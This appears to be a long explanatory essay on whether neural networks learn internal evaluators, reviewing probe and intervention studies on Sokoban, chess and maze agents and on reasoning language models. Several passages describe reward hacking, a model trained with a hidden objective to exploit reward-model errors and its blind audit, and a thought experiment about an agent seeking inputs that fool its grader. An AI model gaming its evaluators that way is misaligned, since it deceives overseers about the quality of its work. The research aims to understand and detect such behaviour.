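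Language models are the harder case, because their usual training methods don't give the finished model a part that predicts reward. One critic of Turner nevertheless insists that language models do optimize reward, and that this results in reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the intended task.

But reward hacking during training fits both explanations. The Llama model that refuses to write essays might predict how its judge will score an answer, or it might have a habit that training strengthened because refusals scored well. A researcher could test this by telling the model, without retraining it, that a different judge now penalizes refusals. A model that predicts scores might then write the essay, while one with a fixed habit would keep refusing.

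## Experiments on game-playing networks that were given no search

Besides testing behaviour by telling a model that its judge has changed, researchers can look for a grader in the model's activations. They have made the most progress with networks that play games, where the options are few and it is usually clear which one is best. Most of the networks in these studies choose moves without an external search program, so if they compare options at all, they do it internally.

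### Probes and interventions

To read a quantity from a trained network's activations, researchers freeze the network and fit a probe. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes probes as tools for the investigator that play no part in how the network works. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum $p \cdot h$ of the activations $h$, with weights $p$ fitted on examples.

An accurate probe suggests that the network represents the quantity, but the probe may have computed the quantity from simpler information. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared its probes with others that received only the raw game board.

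An *intervention* changes the activations to see whether the network's choice changes too. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change that brings a probe's reading up to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

If $p = (3, 4)$ and the activations are $h = (1, 0)$, the reading $p \cdot h$ is 3. To raise it to 28, the formula adds (3, 4) to the activations, which gives (4, 4) and a reading of 12 + 16 = 28. If the network's output then changes to match the new reading, the network uses that information. The main example in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

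When the agent reaches the junction in the earlier maze, a researcher might find that its network represents where the exit is, which way the agent is about to go, or how much each way is worth. Editing any of these could make the agent turn left. But an agent without a grader could also respond to the first two edits, by walking towards the edited exit or following the edited route. To show that the agent uses a grader, the researcher has to raise the score for the left turn, say from 5 to 9, without changing the represented exit or walls, and see the agent turn left.

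*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a way to test what a value estimate responds to in the game Crafter, where an agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. The test adds a diamond to the scene, with or without the pickaxe, and compares a frozen critic's predictions. A critic that has only learned to associate diamonds with reward would raise its estimate in both cases, while one that has learned that mining requires the pickaxe would raise it only when the agent has one. A critic that passes this test may still have no influence on the actor.

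### A Sokoban agent that plays better after waiting

Much of this research uses Sokoban, the puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. It keeps these activations in a grid that matches the squares of the level, and the best version runs its three layers three times before each move.

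The engineers gave DRC no search algorithm and no simulator. They trained it with an actor-critic method in which one network outputs both the policy and the value, and the value serves only as a baseline. After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and a network with a built-in mechanism for predicting future states solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change while they waited, yet the agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing. Guez and colleagues count this as a sign of planning because they define a planner by its behaviour, as something that copes with new situations, learns from little data and benefits from time to think. On this evidence alone, the agent has a grader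 only in the implied sense, because it might spend the extra time either comparing routes or working out a single one.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own version, with 1.29 million parameters, and measured the effect of waiting. Six steps of waiting raised the success rate on medium levels by a net 4.7 percentage points. It turned 6.9% of the levels from failures into successes and 2.2% from successes into failures. In the levels that the agent solved only with waiting, it had otherwise been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

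Early in a level, the agent also often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles, so most of them seem to give the agent extra time, as waiting does.

### Reading and editing the agent's plans

Bush and colleagues trained a similar DRC agent and used linear probes to predict two things about every square. One was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and the other was the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe had only 160 weights and used only the activations at that square, but the probes did far better than ones trained on the raw board. When drawn as arrows on the level, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and they become more accurate while the agent waits.

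To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 of them the agent has to walk to the boxes, and in the other 200 it has to push a box. The researchers edited the activations along the short route towards "never", and those at the start of the long route towards the direction that leads onto it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

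| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Edits from random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The agent therefore represents a plan and acts on it. But the edits changed the plan directly, rather than raising a score for the long route and letting the agent choose it, so they don't show that the agent uses a grader. Bush and colleagues include evaluation in their definition of planning, and their evidence that the agent evaluates plans is a set of examples. In one, the decoded plan first takes a direct route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one. An agent that scored both routes would do this, but so would an agent with a rule for repairing broken routes.

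Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on difficult standard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Editing a box's planned direction changed the push as intended in 49% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. Edits that would have got the box stuck tended to fail. This looks like a check on the proposed push, but the researchers suggest these edits failed because they changed only the current square, so the activations for other squares still contradicted them.

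They also looked for scores directly and didn't find any attached to particular plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

### How one route beats another

The next analysis partly reversed that conclusion. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each of the 2024 network's 96 channels, which are grids with one activation per square. They found that 59 channels hold parts of routes. For example, one is active on squares from which a box will move down.

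The network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and at the targets. Small sets of weights then extend each piece one square at a time, either straight on or around a corner, until the pieces meet. If a piece runs into a wall, the network produces negative activation there, which spreads back along the route and weakens it. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and soon only the stronger one remains active.

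Suppose the activation on a box's square is 0.6 for "down" and 0.5 for "right", so the network at first selects "down". If the downward route then hits a wall several squares away, and negative activation comes back and lowers the 0.6 to 0.3, the network switches to "right".

The researchers tested parts of this account by altering the network. In one level, they forced the activations on some wall squares to be positive. The network no longer backtracked, and its plan went straight through the wall. In another level, they deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active. Editing channels to change the agent's next move worked in 86% of cases for the channels that hold boxes' routes and in 53% for those that hold the agent's own route, compared with 21% for the earlier probe of the agent's route. The probes had given weight to channels that were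 merely correlated with the plan. The researchers also found the mechanism for choosing between directions in four other training runs.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a Q-function and present the network as an actual example of a mesa-optimizer. The comparison is reasonable. Any network's logits compete in some sense, but these activations also depend on what lies further along a route, because targets raise them and walls lower them. They are the closest thing in any of these studies to a grader that the network uses. The evidence is not clean, because one number serves as both plan and score. Raising the activation for "right" makes that route score higher and also writes it into the plan, so the test from the maze, which changes only the score, has no exact equivalent here.

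The score isn't an estimate of return, either, because long routes take more steps but their activations are no weaker. The agent usually prefers short routes because their pieces meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

A rare failure in the 2024 paper supports the same conclusion. In one level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, pushes it off again to make room for a second box, and repeats this indefinitely. Removing a box loses the point gained by placing it, and every step reduces the return, so an agent that compared whole plans by expected return would stop. The 2025 analysis found that the network plans for each box separately, which probably explains the loop, since no part of the network grades the combined plan.

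So the network scores whether a route gets a box to a target, and the scores affect which route it takes.

### Where the value estimate comes from

The Sokoban network is good evidence that model-free reinforcement learning can create a limited grader that the network uses, without anyone designing it. It is much weaker evidence that training usually does so, because researchers chose this network after seeing it behave like a planner. The network's value head also shares a trunk with its policy head, so some of what looks like evaluation might come from the critic's training.

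The 2024 study used probes to predict the value head's output from the network's activations. Probes given the whole grid of activations explained 97.7–99.7% of the variation in that output, depending on the layer. That is a represented grader, as expected, because training had fitted the value head to compute the same number from these layers. Probes given a single square explained only 41–79%, and the researchers could not see the values of different plans in those probes' readings.

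A probe that received only the average of each channel over the grid still explained 95.2–99.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues think it was counting the squares on the agent's planned route. A solved level earns 14 points, one for each of four boxes and ten for finishing, less 0.1 per step. Ignoring discounting, a 30-step solution is worth 11 and a 50-step solution is worth 9, so the length of the plan nearly determines the value. In 2025, they suggested that the value head itself counts active squares in the route channels.

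If so, the network derives its value estimate from its plan, whereas the agent with the table derives its choice from its values. The score that helps choose a route also differs from the quantity the critic learned.

The critic may still have helped to create the route channels. Its loss also trained the shared layers, and a record of the planned route would help it predict the return. Researchers could test this by training the same network with a separate critic, or with none, and looking for the same channels.

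### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input position. The network plays well even without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one version won all five games against a human rated above 2100 while running the network once per move.

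In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and tested whether the policy network looks ahead internally. They used puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

Part of their evidence comes from *activation patching*. They run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copy the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's preference for the right move drops sharply, that square held information important to that choice. The squares on which later moves would land had unusually large effects, even though the network was only choosing the first move. They also switched off individual attention heads, the parts that carry information between squares, and found further evidence that some heads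 connect later moves with earlier ones. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The network therefore represents a line of play and uses it. As in Sokoban, this is a plan, and the experiments didn't test whether raising one line's score would make the network switch to it. They also used puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so they don't show how common look-ahead is in ordinary positions.

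*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found look-ahead of up to seven moves and signs that the network considers more than one sequence of moves. Both depended heavily on the position. If the network does consider several sequences, it needs some way to choose between them. This makes an internal grader more plausible but does not locate one.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles in which a middle layer of the network favours the right move but the final output doesn't. Look-ahead still worked in these cases, but learned priors, which are the network's preferences about certain kinds of move, overrode it. This fits Turner's picture of several influences on a decision better than it fits a single grader that makes the final choice, although a grader could also give weight to such preferences.

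The origin of the look-ahead is less certain than its existence. Leela's policy head was trained to imitate a search, as AlphaZero's was, so its look-ahead may be a compressed copy of what that search found. The Sokoban agent was not trained to imitate a search, so it is better evidence of what reinforcement learning creates by itself.

Results from other board games also suggest that networks learn a good deal from search. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied AlphaZero in the game of Hex and found that concepts appear in the search before the network learns to encode them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, gave the search a preference for certain tactical moves during training, then removed it and measured how often the network answered a threat that it had to block. In Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the rate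 was 26.3%, compared with 13.8% for networks trained without the preference. In Go, the rates were 33.8% and 0.6%. The networks kept a habit they had learned from the search, but they still missed most of the threats.

Leela's policy and value heads also share a trunk, so a value estimate found in the trunk might be used only by the value head. KataGo's network has more heads and, according to Wang and colleagues, also learns to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. Even a record of future moves in such a network might exist only because engineers trained the network to predict moves.

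### Strong chess from an engine's evaluations

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a chess network that people often cite as playing at grandmaster level without search. The network is a poor test of whether training creates graders, because it is itself a grader. It learned to predict how good each move is, and it plays by scoring the legal moves and choosing the highest-scoring one. It is a much larger version of the agent with the table.

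The network learned to reproduce Stockfish 16's evaluations by supervised training, so its scores did not come from reinforcement learning. According to *Stop Regressing* (2024), the training data were 10 million games annotated by Stockfish 16, which yielded 15 billion examples. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that the largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. The researchers also tested a version that predicts the move directly and has no explicit scores.

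These results bear on the argument that a network can store evaluations instead of repeating them. With a single pass per move, the network captured much of what Stockfish finds by searching. *Stop Regressing* improved on the results from the same set-up by changing how the network represents its target values. On puzzles, its network came close to AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move. But the largest model of Ruoss and colleagues didn't match Stockfish, so storage had limits here too. They add that Leela's networks, which were trained by reinforcement learning, have higher ratings than theirs when neither uses search.

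### Cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, studied an agent trained to find a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the trained agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

The researchers identified eleven channels that track the cheese's location. By replacing the activations in these channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, they could partly steer the agent towards that location. But when the activations came from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right corner instead.

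These channels represent the cheese's location, which the agent uses, rather than a score. Editing them is like moving the cheese, and an agent that walks towards cheese without comparing options would respond the same way. So the steering shows that the cheese affects the agent's choice, but not that the agent grades its routes.

The trips to the corner suggest that the agent doesn't grade routes only by how close they get to the cheese, because the edit should then have sent it to the bottom right. It seems to have at least two goals that control its behavior in different situations, as Turner's account of values predicts. But a single grader that gives points for both the cheese and the corner could produce the same trips. Telling these two explanations apart would require an edit that changes the strength of one goal without moving its location.

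### From small networks to larger ones

All of these networks are small by current standards. The Sokoban network has about 6,000 times fewer parameters than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learned to refuse essays, and the 109-million-parameter version of Leela has about 70 times fewer. The safest conclusion to draw from these experiments is that a network can learn to form plans, and to choose between routes by the strength of an internal signal, without a built-in search algorithm. They don't show how often larger networks do this, or in what form.

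Sokoban suits DRC unusually well. The network's grid of activations matches the level's grid, the same rules apply on every square, and the network can lengthen a route by repeating one small step. A written task has no such layout. Some results don't depend on the recurrent design, since Taufeeque and colleagues also found a represented plan in a feedforward network. However, that network can't improve its plan by waiting. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a few other agents and a second game, but they regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

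Even within Sokoban, the mechanism has a limited range. In 2024, the network solved simple zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however much extra time it had. The later analysis found that multiplying some of the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve similar levels of up to 25 by 25. The network had learned a general procedure for extending routes, but its signal was too weak to cover distances much longer than those in training.

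Larger networks have more room for general evaluation, but also for stored answers and rules of thumb, so size alone doesn't favour either. They are also much harder to examine. Researchers inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand and couldn't label 21 of them.

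## Experiments on evaluation inside language models

A language model writes out much of its work, though its activations have no layout like the squares of a Sokoban level. A reasoning model, which has learned to write a long chain of reasoning before its final answer, often reaches an answer, writes "Wait" and rechecks it. Researchers can mark each intermediate answer right or wrong, then test whether the activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones and whether the model uses this distinction.

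### Reading correctness from activations

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Five were *distilled*, meaning they had learned by imitating reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Only the sixth, QwQ-32B, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers cut each chain of reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another language model grade the answer in each piece, and fitted a probe to the activations at the end of each piece.

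A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Probes on the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.84 on the MATH set of competition problems, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles. On a distilled 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 on AIME. Accuracy is less informative here. On MATH, a probe on the smaller model was right about 79% of the time, but about 77% of that model's intermediate answers were correct, so calling every answer correct would have done almost as well.

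The probe's scores also worked fairly well as probabilities. On new MATH problems, they were off by about 3 percentage points on average. The average error was 25 points when a probe fitted to school-level problems scored answers to the harder AIME problems.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the 8-billion-parameter model early. As soon as an answer scored above 0.85, they cut off the reasoning and kept that answer. This saved about 24% of the tokens and reduced accuracy on MATH from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens, and accuracy did not fall. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same length.

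So the model contains a represented grader but does not fully use it. If it did, it would have stopped at those points by itself. The model with the probe attached has a used grader, but engineers added the part that acts on the score, much as they do when a verifier picks among finished answers.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can get a good AUROC just by detecting hard questions, without evaluating the answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checks for this by including question difficulty in the baseline. Activations from early in the reasoning add little to that baseline when the probe compares answers to different questions, but they still help it separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

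In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison. On 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved on some attempts but not others, their probe gave the wrong attempts an average error score of 0.48 and the right ones 0.28. The one reasoning model in the study, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, showed no significant difference, although only 14 of its problems had mixed results.

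Across problems, the probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.95. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed gave 0.82, and asking the model how confident it was gave 0.67. The model rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong, so its stated confidence reflected little of the information the probe detected.

A probe on only the first reasoning step scored 0.79, while a classifier using the text of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the model conceals its errors. That seems too strong to me, because the classifier considered only which words appeared, and a better method might have found more in the same text.

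### Estimates of value and surprise

A model might also keep a value estimate, which would be available even before the first word of an answer. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to look for such an estimate, using bootstrapping, as engineers do when training a critic. They then removed most of the probe's inputs to see how few it needed. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, the probe predicted success about as well from less than 1% of the numbers in a layer's activations as from the whole layer. The researchers call these "value neurons", by analogy with the brain.

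The prediction was weak before the answer began. Its AUROC averaged 0.67 across four smaller models and two tests, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. By the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

The same researchers looked for reward-prediction errors, the quantity $\delta$ that a critic supplies during training. If a paragraph raises the chance of a right answer from 0.4 to 0.9, the error is +0.5. To estimate these chances, they had the model finish its answer many times from each paragraph break. A probe reading a similarly small set of neurons predicted the larger changes. A neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step in one example, and dipped where the reasoning went wrong in another. When a search program used this probe to choose among four candidates at each paragraph break, accuracy on mathematics averaged 72.3% over three models, compared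 with 66.1% when the choice was random.

To test whether the model itself needs the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried. Zeroing random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%, and zeroing value neurons in one of the layers hardly affected the model's recall of facts.

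The model's reasoning depends on these neurons, but that doesn't show that it uses their estimate to choose its steps. Damaging a maze agent's record of the walls would also stop it from finding the exit, even though that record isn't a grader. A better test would raise the estimate for one possible next step and see whether the model takes that step. The researchers call their causal evidence preliminary and warn that the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, which could make the damage worse for reasons unrelated to the estimate. The experiment therefore shows that the model represents a grader, but whether the model uses it remains open.

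### Attempts to improve answers with the signal

Yuan and colleagues tested whether activations that reveal a model's mistakes can also be used to fix them. Pushing the activations away from the "error" direction while the model wrote changed accuracy by −6 to +4 points. Using the probe to choose among 12 answers gave the 3-billion-parameter model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for majority voting and 88% for a perfect judge. Blending in activations from a correct solution could ruin the output completely.

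They conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal. One of their results doesn't fit this conclusion well. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems with mixed outcomes, though the sample seems to have been very small.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, reached a similar conclusion with a 3-million-parameter model. It solves puzzles in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target, and it can return to an earlier state when an approach fails. By the end of a solution, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers used three methods to find directions in the model's activations, but none of these directions consistently improved the answers when added to the activations. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026),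 a student model asks a teacher model questions, and a probe on the student predicts whether it will succeed. Interventions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to make a wrong one correct.

These experiments test whether the signal can improve reasoning, but a model can use a grader that fails this test. Raising the maze agent's score for the left turn makes its route worse, even though the agent uses the score. Similarly, raising a language model's estimate that its answer is right might make it stop checking, which can't correct a wrong answer. A more direct test of whether the model uses the estimate is to change it and see whether that affects if the model stops or carries on.

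### Deciding whether an answer works

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning (*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*). The task was a simpler version of the number puzzle, and the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries one combination after another, writing "not 28" after each failure and "this works" when it reaches 40 × 14 / 20.

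A probe could usually detect, with over 90% accuracy, whether the model had found a solution just before it gave its verdict. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model accept a wrong attempt or reject a right one. The researchers also traced the check to attention heads that attend to the target number in the prompt. Switching off three of the model's 576 heads made it reject correct solutions nearly every time and keep searching.

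This network, trained by reinforcement learning, contains a grader that it uses. The model computes a verdict on each attempt, and the verdict determines whether the model stops. But the verdict is close to a yes or no, and the check is unusually easy because the prompt contains the number to compare against, while most problems don't state their answer.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In about 87% of runs the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet it proposed an answer about eight times on average before finishing. The researchers interrupted the models after these proposals and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They then took the difference between the average activations at high and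 low ratings, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations just after it proposed an answer.

The table shows how this changed the probability of the next word being one like "Wait" or "But", which usually means the model is about to recheck its work.

| Model | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −22 points | +36 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | −22 points | +42 points |
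| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −34 points | +40 points |

Keeping the models' confidence raised from one proposed answer onwards made them propose about four fewer answers after it and write 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Lowering their confidence made them write more and propose answers more often.

The evaluation and the decision can be partly separated here, unlike the plan and the score in the Sokoban network. Cheng and colleagues also computed a direction for stopping from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. This direction changed the chance of rechecking about as much as the confidence direction did, but it hardly changed the models' confidence ratings. The confidence direction therefore seems to represent an evaluation that influences the decision to stop, and not just the decision itself.

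This is the best evidence that general reasoning models contain a grader and use it, although confidence is probably only one of several influences on whether the model stops. Without any intervention, the confidence ratings correlated only weakly with whether the model stopped (0.15, where the highest possible value was about 0.59). Another limitation is that the score measures the model's confidence, which can be high when the answer is wrong.

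### What existed before reinforcement learning

Finding a grader in a model after reinforcement learning doesn't show that reinforcement learning created it. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base model they had started from. When given five worked examples to copy, the base model also checked its attempts, and switching off the same kind of attention head disrupted the check. The three heads that controlled the trained model's verdict had a smaller effect in the base model. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

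In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found something similar for backtracking. They computed a direction from a base Llama model's activations on the words shortly before each backtrack in reasoning text. Adding this direction to the distilled reasoning version of the model made it backtrack, while adding it to the base model did not. So the representation already existed, and later training connected it to a new behaviour. However, that training was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the direction may not represent a grade, since it was often active when no backtracking followed.

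Other results also indicate that a correctness signal doesn't require reinforcement learning on reasoning. The 3-million-parameter puzzle model learned entirely by imitating the output of a search program. Yuan and colleagues found the signal in eight models without special training in reasoning. However, Zhang and colleagues found it much weaker in an ordinary Llama chat model than in the distilled version, and suggest that training on long reasoning enhances it. But the probe was tested on quite different texts from the two models, which may explain some of the gap.

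Reinforcement learning may also change when a model rechecks its work. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports 24.2 instances of backtracking per solution before reinforcement learning and 23.9 after. The trained model backtracked more than before in its correct solutions and less in its wrong ones. It might have learned to judge when rechecking is worthwhile, but the average for correct solutions would also rise if training let it solve harder problems, which need more backtracking.

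Following a signal through training would help settle this. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) fits new probes to successive versions of a small mathematics model during GRPO, but these probes measure the difficulty of the question, not the quality of the model's own work. On current evidence, reinforcement learning seems to strengthen an evaluation the model already had, or give it a new role, more often than it creates one from nothing.

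### DeepSeekMath-V2

Designers can also reward a model for grading itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes doing this for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning and many problems have no numerical answer to check.

The researchers began by training a verifier. Experts scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatal flaws. The verifier read a proof, listed its problems and gave a score, and it earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's. However, it could invent a flaw in a bad proof and still get full reward for the right score. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to rate whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's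 analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Next, they trained a generator to write proofs, starting from the verifier's weights. Generators tended to call their own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore had the generator follow each proof with an analysis and a score of its own, and rewarded both parts:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and $m$ is the quality of the generator's analysis. An answer in the wrong format gets zero reward. The table shows the reward when $m = 1$.

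| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets more reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for claiming success, and far more for fixing the proof. It therefore has an incentive to find and repair flaws before it finishes.

As the generator improved, the flaws in its proofs became harder to spot, and the researchers used these proofs to train a better verifier. They labelled each proof by running many independent analyses and using meta-verification to confirm any problems found. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

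At run time, the generator can write a proof, score it, and try again with its previous output as input. The loop ends when it gives itself a perfect score or reaches the limit, which was eight attempts in the main test. On 31 shortlisted problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof quality rose substantially with more attempts. Using the generator's own scores to select the best of 32 final proofs for each problem gave proofs that were much better than average. The verifier measured both improvements, so they could partly reflect errors that it shares with the generator.

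In a larger search, the same model wrote and graded many proofs in parallel, and human experts checked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues don't report results for a generator trained without the reward for self-scoring, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed.

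DeepSeekMath-V2 contains a grader and uses it, since the score the model writes decides whether it tries again. Nobody built a separate module for grading, and the verifier and generator can share one set of weights. But the designers specified the scoring rules, rewarded accurate scores and wrote the loop that uses those scores. The model learned to grade through reinforcement learning because grading was part of its task.

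### A model that learned what reward models like

A model can also represent a grader outside itself. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models. They first taught it about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors.

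The model later exploited other errors that it had learned about but never practised exploiting. Habits that training strengthened one by one can't easily explain this, though they could still explain why the Llama model refused to write essays. The model's knowledge of the grader changed its behaviour, so it used a representation of what the grader rewards. It may not have computed a numerical score for each possible answer, since it could have followed a remembered list of features that reward models score highly.

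Four teams then audited the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal features, prompting it to behave in revealing ways and searching its training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data and did not find the objective.

This model comes the closest of these to grader-optimization, because it favoured what it expected reward models to score highly even when that made the answer worse for the user. It shows that a language model can acquire such an objective and apply it to new cases. Because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the incentive, the experiment does not measure how often ordinary reinforcement learning would produce the same objective.

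## Whether an agent that contains a grader aims at high grades

Marks and colleagues' model favoured answers because it expected reward models to score them highly. A reasoning model that rechecks its answer before stopping also uses a grade, but it may be aiming only at the right answer. Turner, writing about grader-optimization, argues that this difference in aim matters more as agents become more capable. His critics doubt that we can clearly distinguish the two aims, or that agents with one aim are safer than agents with the other.

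### Evaluation-child and value-child

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* illustrates the argument with a boy who has been misbehaving at school and whose mother can change what he cares about. She could turn him into *value-child*, who cares about working hard and behaving well, or *evaluation-child*, who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Evaluation-child therefore imagines each day how she would rate his possible plans and picks the one with the highest rating.

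At first, both boys study and behave. Then evaluation-child works out that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her rate a plan slightly higher if it keeps him near the gym. He starts working a little less and spending more time there. As he gets smarter, he studies how her judgment works and eventually finds that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted, his model of her gives the plan a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The scribbles have nothing to do with school, but he judges plans only by that rating, so he considers this the best plan.

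Value-child may become just as smart, but he has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they wouldn't make him work any harder. He also avoids thoughts he expects to lead him astray. In a longer version of the story, he walks away from friends discussing a video game before math class, because he predicts he would daydream about it during the lesson.

Turner concludes that an agent that wants high grades will search for inputs that fool the grader, whatever the grader is supposed to measure. An agent that values diamonds uses its estimates of how many diamonds each plan would produce only to choose among plans. The optimizer's curse can make either agent pick an overrated plan, but only the agent that wants high grades has a reason to look for plans that its grader overrates.

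An agent can exploit a grader without tampering with anything. If the grader is a rule such as "how highly would Albert Einstein rate this plan?", the agent could exploit it by finding plans that would have fooled Einstein. Turner also thinks simple goals don't help much, since a grader for moving a single strawberry would have the same problem as a grader for human values.

Turner doubts that making the grader smarter along with the actor would solve this problem. Judging a plan is often easier than devising one, but he argues that this advantage disappears if the actor knows how the grader works and designs its plans to exploit that. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, although the repeated failures to secure KataGo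 make them easier to believe.

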